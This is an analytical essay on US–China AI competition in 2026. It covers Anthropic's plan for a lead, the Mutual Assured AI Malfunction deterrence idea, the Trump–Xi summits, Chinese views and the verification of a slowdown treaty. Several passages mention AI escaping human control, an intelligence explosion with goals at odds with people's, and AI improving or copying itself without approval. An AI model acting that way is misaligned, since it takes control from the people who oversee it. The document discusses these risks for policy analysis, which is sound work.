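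Anthropic partly avoids the trap by rejecting the idea of a final victory. It warns that the word "race" gives that false impression, and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" instead. But its hopeful scenario includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression. An advantage large enough to deter the Chinese army would presumably also frighten the Chinese government, so the risk of war remains even if the contest never ends.

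A better answer is that chip controls slow the follower without requiring the leader to hurry. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the US accepts a 10% risk of losing control of its superintelligence to avoid a 20% chance that China builds one. If chip controls cut that 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer than racing, which would still carry the 10% risk.

This defence works only if Washington then holds back, or at least slows down. It also assumes that China's behaviour depends only on what it is able to do. If Chinese officials see the controls as proof that the United States intends to dominate China, they may put more money into AI, or become more willing to blockade Taiwan and cut off the chips that American companies depend on. Katzke and Futerman would rather use the time to reach an agreement that both sides can verify. Chip controls could help there too, because the United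 States could offer to give them up in exchange.

### Sabotage before dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that a losing rival would accept defeat without trying to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw another close to dominating the world through AI would first spy on it, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and if necessary bomb its data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance.

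The three think this deterrence already exists in a rough form and want governments to make it steadier. They suggest that governments make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, and that companies build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They still want the United States to compete, and they favour making more chips at home and keeping closer track of where advanced chips go. These measures overlap with Anthropic's plan, but the three think a crash programme to reach superintelligence first would provoke an attack.

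Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND are among those who doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival's research is to some dangerous point. A better algorithm doesn't show up on a satellite photograph. Bombing a data centre in Texas would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, which makes the threat hard to believe.

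Sabotage might not achieve much either. If one successful attack delays the leader by three months, China would need four to erase a 12-month lead, and American security would surely improve after the first. Three months could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, but even destroying a data centre may not delay the leader enough once the AI can improve itself with fewer chips or the company has copies of its work elsewhere.

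In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea against such criticism. They argue that nuclear deterrence lasted even though its limits were also unclear. They add that AI companies are much easier to spy on than a weapons laboratory, so a rival may know more about their progress than critics assume. The reply is fair, but good spying helps theft as much as sabotage. A Chinese government that could see into Anthropic's computers well enough to judge when to attack might copy the model instead.

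MAIM can be dangerous even if it fails as deterrence, which is a problem for Anthropic's plan. A company that publicly announces a plan for a two-year lead gives its rival two years to prepare. Chinese officials might decide that a modest cyberattack in 2027 would be safer than a desperate one in 2028, and they might misjudge how Washington would respond.

### A race that begins as a story

Some scholars object to the assumption that there is a race to win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and those of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it makes researchers less willing to share safety work and persuades each government that the other has already started racing.

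Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, agreed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" was the wrong description. In an arms race, two countries build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was far too small for that. Even at that level of spending, he saw a danger that armies would rush untested systems into service because they feared that others were doing so.

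Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then American companies and officials often justified rapid development by pointing to a Chinese drive for superintelligence. He found little evidence of such a drive by the Chinese government, and argued that the claim could become self-fulfilling if Beijing came to believe that Washington was seeking permanent dominance.

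This criticism partly applies to Anthropic's paper, which warns against the word "race" but a few paragraphs later calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". The paper gives reasonably solid evidence that China wants to lead in AI, including tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips. But wanting to lead in AI is different from trying to reach superintelligence first, and what China's government says about its aims is a separate question.

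The evidence on distillation is similarly ambiguous. It shows that Chinese companies want models as good as Claude and will go to some trouble to get them. But a developer that trains mainly on the answers of another company's model will find it hard to surpass that model this way. One would expect distillation both from companies that want good products at low cost and from a country that intends to sprint later.

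Anthropic could reasonably reply that the US can't wait for certainty. If the lead is eight months and an intelligence explosion takes a year, proof that China had begun racing might come too late to respond. This is true, and the same reasoning applies in Beijing. A Chinese official who reads that American companies plan to be two years ahead by 2028, with "leverage" over his country on trade and AI, could conclude that China should speed up even if he doesn't believe in superintelligence. The best way out would be to combine measures that make sense whether or not the rival is racing, such as better security against theft, with an offer to China that doesn't depend on its having already lost.

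### Being first or using it best

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters as much as many people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines earlier industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Often, these countries did not lead the most prominent new industry.

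In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other powers. Ding attributes this to America's wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to take the lead because of its success in electronics and memory chips. Japan never did, and Ding argues that this was because the United States was better at using computers in every kind of business. In both cases the process took decades.

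If AI follows this pattern, an extra year at the frontier matters less than having plenty of people who know how to use last year's model, and China would not need to catch up. DW describes how Chinese companies have responded to the chip shortage by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so his theory doesn't predict that China will win.

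Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It lists domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts in the competition and concedes that China could overcome a deficit in "intelligence" by using nearly-as-good AI more effectively. It still ranks intelligence first, partly for military reasons. It claims that a government that gets a better model for finding software flaws or guiding a swarm of drones can deploy it within weeks, without waiting for factories to reorganise.

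This seems right for hacking. Finding flaws in someone else's software needs a model and a few skilled people, but defending against such a model requires thousands of organisations to install the repairs. Firefox's developers could use Mythos quickly because they already had engineers who knew the code and a system for sending out updates. A small hospital or a water company may have neither. So Ding's argument holds for defence even where it fails for attack, and a country with a long lead could still be badly exposed.

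The deeper objection to Ding is that his cases involve machines that people had to install. An AI that could do an engineer's work could also redesign the factory and train its staff, and diffusion might then take years instead of decades. Nobody has seen this happen across an economy, so for now the history is a reason to think that a lead of a few months matters less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Slow diffusion also reduces the disadvantage of caution, since a government that delayed the next model by six months for testing could spend the time getting more use out of the current one.

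### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to develop self-improving AI before its rivals do, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that a few could gain too much power from it. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The next day the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

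The signatories hold very different views on AI. Thomas Dietterich, who had found AI Impacts' survey too alarmist to answer, signed alongside Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The Nobel economist Oliver Hart also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all object to the same thing. The text also criticises Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and someone who wants faster AI could sign for that reason alone. The signatures are therefore good evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that experts agree about racing.

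Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' charges against Anthropic. They say the company warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. They also say that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The charge about pausing is the most relevant to the argument for a lead. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do may let a less careful company take the lead, and Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek can all reason this way too, and if they do, nobody pauses. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma therefore applies to companies as well as states.

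Anthropic had answered a similar accusation before the statement appeared. When a departing researcher said that it was "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of weakening that policy. A company can also have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still have too few. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

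In 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, let METR's staff inside and, through Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. But it also improved its models about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. Someone who believes that a careful company must be in front to set an example will see no contradiction. To test that belief, Anthropic would have to say in advance how many months of a lead it would give up, and what evidence would make it do so. *2028* sets a target for the size of the lead but not for how much of it to give up.

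## The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI was a main subject at the last two. The race claim assumes that each government wants above all to reach AGI first and will avoid anything that slows its own developers. Trump often talked as if that were true of the United States. The evidence about China is less clear, and neither government has behaved quite as the claim predicts.

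### What each government wants

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI policy of July 2025, called for looser regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries. It mostly used "winning" to mean having the largest AI industry, so that the United States sets the world's technical standards and gains economically and militarily. A country could pursue that goal without trying to build a superintelligence.

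Trump has since renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the term in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The website menu above the White House's press release *ICYMI* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the top priorities. In American government usage, SI therefore includes ordinary chatbots, so a policy of leading in SI is not a decision to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

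China's main plans focus on using AI and influencing how other countries govern it. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. The following month the government published its "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 90% of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each new result by whether it brings AGI closer. China's approach resembles the one Ding thinks wins industrial revolutions.

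American chip policy doesn't fit an all-out race for AGI very well. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would be strange if it expected a decisive contest within two or three years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, but the advances of 2026 have made that argument out of date. The sales make more sense if the aim is market share. But Washington later tightened its limits on AI chips, just before the November meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

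### September in Washington

Xi came to Washington in late September for his first state visit to the United States in 11 years. Earlier that month Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman had said he was scaling back OpenAI's development. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote in a post quoted by ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both presidents rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

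Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow in November. In the Chinese account, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi spoke of *continuing* a dialogue and of jointly preventing the misuse of AI. The two countries had already held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

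An incident channel could make war less likely even if neither side slows down. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might take it for the first move of an attack. But the channel would not keep either side from skipping safety tests, and it works only if the side at fault knows what its system has done and is willing to admit it.

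On the Saturday the summit's results came out, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also rejected working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

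Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work. Trump believes the country has that lead and treats it as a reason to keep going. His position supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether this administration would use a lead for safety.

The two sides also differed slightly on what they had agreed at the summit. The White House said both countries would use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of the term and respects it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

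### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards there were three accounts of what they had decided about AI:

| Account | Date | AI outcome | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | 19 November | Xi said the countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control | Official written summary |
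| Trump | 20 November | He and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails" | Spoken remark |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | 20 November | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Television interview |

The Chinese summary, in People's Daily Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. The omission is more significant because Xinhua writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but presents the sentence about AI as something Xi said. Xinhua also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", two months after he rejected cooperating with China on the technology.

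Bessent described the military agreement to the business channel CNBC after returning from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The presidents may well have said what Bessent reported, but China's official record contains no commitment by either military.

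Bessent's words leave the scope of the understanding unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first standard would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might not. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that somebody could cancel it. Bessent also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, so even he doesn't present it as a limit on the AI race.

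In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons but is less firm.

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's opposition doesn't rule out guardrails between the two countries alone, which he seems to prefer.

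### The *Qiushi* article

Three days before the meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning about AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Hinton and Bengio have similar fears. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership thinks, and Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

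One reason for caution is that the Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, without AI repeatedly improving itself. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The article doesn't call for slowing down, so the Chinese government could accept all of it and still conclude that China needs its own advanced AI, with better controls.

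Other officials worry about different things. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, listed six major risks from AI and put the threat to the country's political system and ideology first. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public as a precaution, but Chen saw a rival with a powerful new way to find flaws in Chinese systems.

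### Laboratory heads, security experts and students

Chinese companies talk about AGI more openly than their government does. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they might expect a very useful product, whereas Christiano expects something that could overthrow a government.

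The two sides may also expect to reach human-level AI by different routes. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine it developing slowly through robots and other contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. She points out that each vision suits its country's resources, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. Each side could therefore fail to recognise what the other is building.

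Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who considers himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions to alignment and security. If he is right, an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies somewhat too, because they would have less to copy. But they would also be relying on American companies to solve alignment in time.

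The main surveys about when AGI might arrive include few people who work in China, and other sources on Chinese experts' views are poor substitutes. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University asked dozens of senior Chinese experts about the external dangers facing China in 2026. They ranked tension over Taiwan first, American efforts to contain Chinese technology third, and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth. Losing control of AI wasn't among the ten dangers listed, but the list covers a single year, so an expert who feared superintelligence in 2030 might have left it out. The survey is better evidence of how Chinese experts see American chip controls, since they ranked technology containment above a crisis in the South China Sea.

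Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at China's two leading universities about AI in April 2024:

| Statement or question | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

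The third row suggests strong support for cooperation, but cooperation is also the government's position. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have given the answers they thought were safest. The survey is also more than two years old, and American opinion has changed a lot since. Corvino and Li mention another Chinese survey, of students and scholars in AI-related fields, in which 76% thought "strong AI" was achievable but most didn't expect it before 2050.

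Some of China's most eminent scientists have gone much further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed a statement with Bengio and others that set out "red lines" for AI, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that governments could verify. The Beijing statement shows that scientists from both countries can agree on a specific limit, which Zhipu's plan for a self-training model might cross. But the signatories chose to attend meetings about AI safety, so they don't represent Chinese researchers in general.

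### What a slowdown agreement would need

Governments would first have to define what they are limiting. Computing power is easier to measure than progress, which nobody can inspect directly. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to let inspectors monitor it.

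An unregistered group would find it very hard to cheat by using a few chips for a long time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit. The limit would also have to fall over the years. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then two years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes nine times as much today. This treaty would stop the most advanced work altogether, but a treaty that only slowed it could set higher limits and raise them on a schedule.

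A limit on training also wouldn't cover AI that does research. In September, 22 researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in a paper that companies report how far they have automated their own research. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a Korean report on the paper, adds that the researchers want regulators to station inspectors inside the companies and be able to reduce or pause the work if a company fails safety standards. Inspectors could track a figure the paper gives for Anthropic, where the share of research tasks that AI finished by itself under human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Any company could make its figure look better by redefining a "task", so inspectors would first have to agree on the definition.

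The proposal is for national regulators, so a treaty would require each government to trust the other's inspectors or let in foreign ones. Foreign inspectors with enough access to check a laboratory might also be able to copy its methods. Counting chips reveals much less, so it would probably come first.

Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation. As a rough test, take Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose the United States stops completely with an eight-month lead, and China secretly continues with part of its former resources:

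| Secret project | Speed compared with before | Progress in a year | Time to erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the chips, half the researchers | 33% | 4 months | 2 years |
| 5% of the chips, all the researchers | 26% | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| 5% of the chips, a tenth of the researchers | 7% | Under 1 month | 9 years |

Cheating would be nearly pointless if inspectors could find any project larger than the third. But the formula is a guess, especially for such small projects, and AI systems could do the work of some of the missing human researchers. The table also assumes that China can't steal anything. If it could copy an unreleased American model, the lead would disappear in a day, so a slowdown depends on good security as much as on inspection.

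Finally, each side needs a reason to keep its word. One reason is fear of an AI that escapes control, if leaders share that fear. Trump compared such fears to "hoaxes", while the *Qiushi* article suggests that at least some people near the top of the Chinese system take them seriously. Another reason is the threat of a renewed race, because a side that cheats gains little if the other quickly finds out and resumes racing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports on a former official who wants Washington to start preparing for attacks on Chinese data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but it could also persuade Beijing to hide its data centres before any inspectors arrive.

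### Could the two countries agree?

Writers who think a deal is possible cite the shared danger and Trump's own traits. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) argued that he was well suited to prevent a race to superintelligence because he liked direct negotiation and worried about nuclear-scale threats. He has since shown that he likes to negotiate, but he has not shown the same worry about AI.

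The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause before they build a superhuman AI researcher, with an international agreement to follow. Pausing first has a practical advantage, since diplomats are unlikely to finish a treaty before 2027, the group's forecast date. They took from September to November to get from an incident channel to a spoken promise. But the first company to pause depends on its American competitors to do the same. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries reach a deal only after both have superintelligence, and they enforce it with specially made chips. The group doesn't recommend this ending as a plan, and the most dangerous step would already have happened by the time of the deal.

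Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, doubts that the two governments will go far. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". The American lead of about eight months also makes agreement harder, because each government could reasonably think that a freeze gave the other the better deal. Beijing would dislike being kept behind, while Washington would fear that Chinese companies could catch up during the freeze by copying what American ones had already built.

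Sheehan accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He says nuclear specialists find the idea hard to support. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but bearable, and a government could risk an imperfect agreement. But Sheehan reports that Bessent, who led the talk of military guardrails in November, has said it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China.

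Thompson often hears people in the American AI industry argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The claim that China won't is still untested. In the public accounts of the two summits, neither president offered the other a slowdown that both sides could verify.
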